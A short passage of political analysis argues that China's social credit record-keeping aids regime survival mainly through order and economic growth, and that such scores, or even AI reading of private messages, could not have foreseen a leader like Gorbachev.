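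Social credit's routine record-keeping may do more for the party's survival than its punishments. Xu argues that most stable dictatorships keep people content by providing public order and long-term economic growth. Records that help a small factory get a loan, or keep a seller of fake medicine out of the market, contribute to both. Nobody has measured how much they contribute, and they would help a democracy just as well.

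A ruler could learn almost nothing from ordinary scores about what a future leader intends. Gorbachev spent more than thirty years in the Soviet Communist Party before he led it, and he did what the party rewarded. To stop someone like him, a ruler would need to know what a loyal official will want once nobody can give him orders. An AI that read Gorbachev's private messages might have found some doubts, but it would also have found them in the messages of many colleagues who could have taken the job instead.
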